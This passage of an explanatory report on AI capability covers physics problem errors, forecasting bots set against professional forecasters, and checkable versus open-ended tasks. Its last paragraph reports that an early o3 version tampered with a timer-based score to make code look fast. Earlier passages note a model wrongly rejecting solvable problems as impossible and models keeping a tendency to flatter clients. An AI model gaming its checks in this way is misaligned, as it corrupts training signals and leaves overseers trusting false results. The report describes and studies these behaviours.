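DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as GPT-6 Astra and solved little more than half as many problems. The two models also differ in ability, so this comparison doesn't show that writing more caused the failures.

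The errors resemble faults from earlier experiments. In a set of linked problems, GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early in its analysis, and the mistake carried through to the later problems. This largely explains why it did worse with web search than without. Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a paper it found online instead of the ones given in the question. On another problem, it repeatedly hit its output limit and never gave a valid answer, although it solved the same problem without web search. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged to the four-dimensional black hole.

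Without web search, GPT-6 Astra also made the worrying mistake of rejecting two solvable problems as impossible, as o4-mini had done with the river-crossing puzzle in 2025.

The results from Chandra and colleagues are strong evidence of accuracy on the sort of problem for which a developer can reward correct answers in training. All their problems had answers, so they didn't test whether models decline to answer when they should. They also ran each model only once under each condition, so the scores don't show whether a model would solve the same problems again.

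### Forecasts about unsettled questions

Forecasting is a harder test of epistemic rationality because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability, so memorizing old exam questions won't help. The model has to weigh incomplete evidence and state how confident it is, and it will do badly over time if it is always very confident.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs, known as bots, with professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals competed against a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

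| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error, based on Wilson's figures, was roughly 6 points in either direction, so either team could be somewhat better. The result does rule out a gap like the one in the second quarter of 2025, unless the summer's questions happened to suit the bots.

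Individual results were less favourable to the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places when Wilson ranked everyone separately, down from nine the previous season. With 274 bots and only ten professionals, some bots would have finished near the top by luck alone.

Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, close to the 2024 result. Many of the weaker bots may have made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

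The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that the best AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Since two separate tests have now given similar results, the best AI systems seem to be about as good as skilled people at assigning probabilities to this kind of question.

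Good forecasts don't guarantee coherent beliefs. A bot could score well on separate questions while giving probabilities for rival outcomes that add up to more than 100%. But it would be hard to score this well with badly calibrated probabilities. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models' beliefs are generally irrational.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

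The most impressive results come from tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones is growing.

Chandra and colleagues describe a similar gap in physics. A concrete calculation comes late in a research project, after someone has built a theory, found a good question about it and turned that question into something a person or machine can compute. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked to suggest new problems they dwell on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have different experiences.

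In Queen and Zou's study, the findings that no longer held were mostly failures of capability, such as bad arithmetic, while those that still held mostly concerned preferences and judgement. That is what we would expect if training improves whatever developers can check. But a model can keep a bias and still improve in other ways. For example, it can become much better at writing legal advice while remaining just as inclined to flatter the client.

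Forecasting is a partial exception, because bots have caught up even though it requires open-ended research and judgement. However, events eventually show which forecasts were right, so developers can measure progress and perhaps train on past questions. A research plan or a career decision may never be shown to be right or wrong. We also know less about how well models do on these tasks, because people disagree about what a good answer is, and a language model used as a judge may prefer its own style.

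An automatic check can miss some of the ways a task goes wrong. METR, a research nonprofit, tested early versions of o3 before its release and found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it altered the calls to the timer so that the code appeared to run implausibly fast. METR noticed and scored these attempts as zero, but a training program that relied on the timer would have rewarded them.
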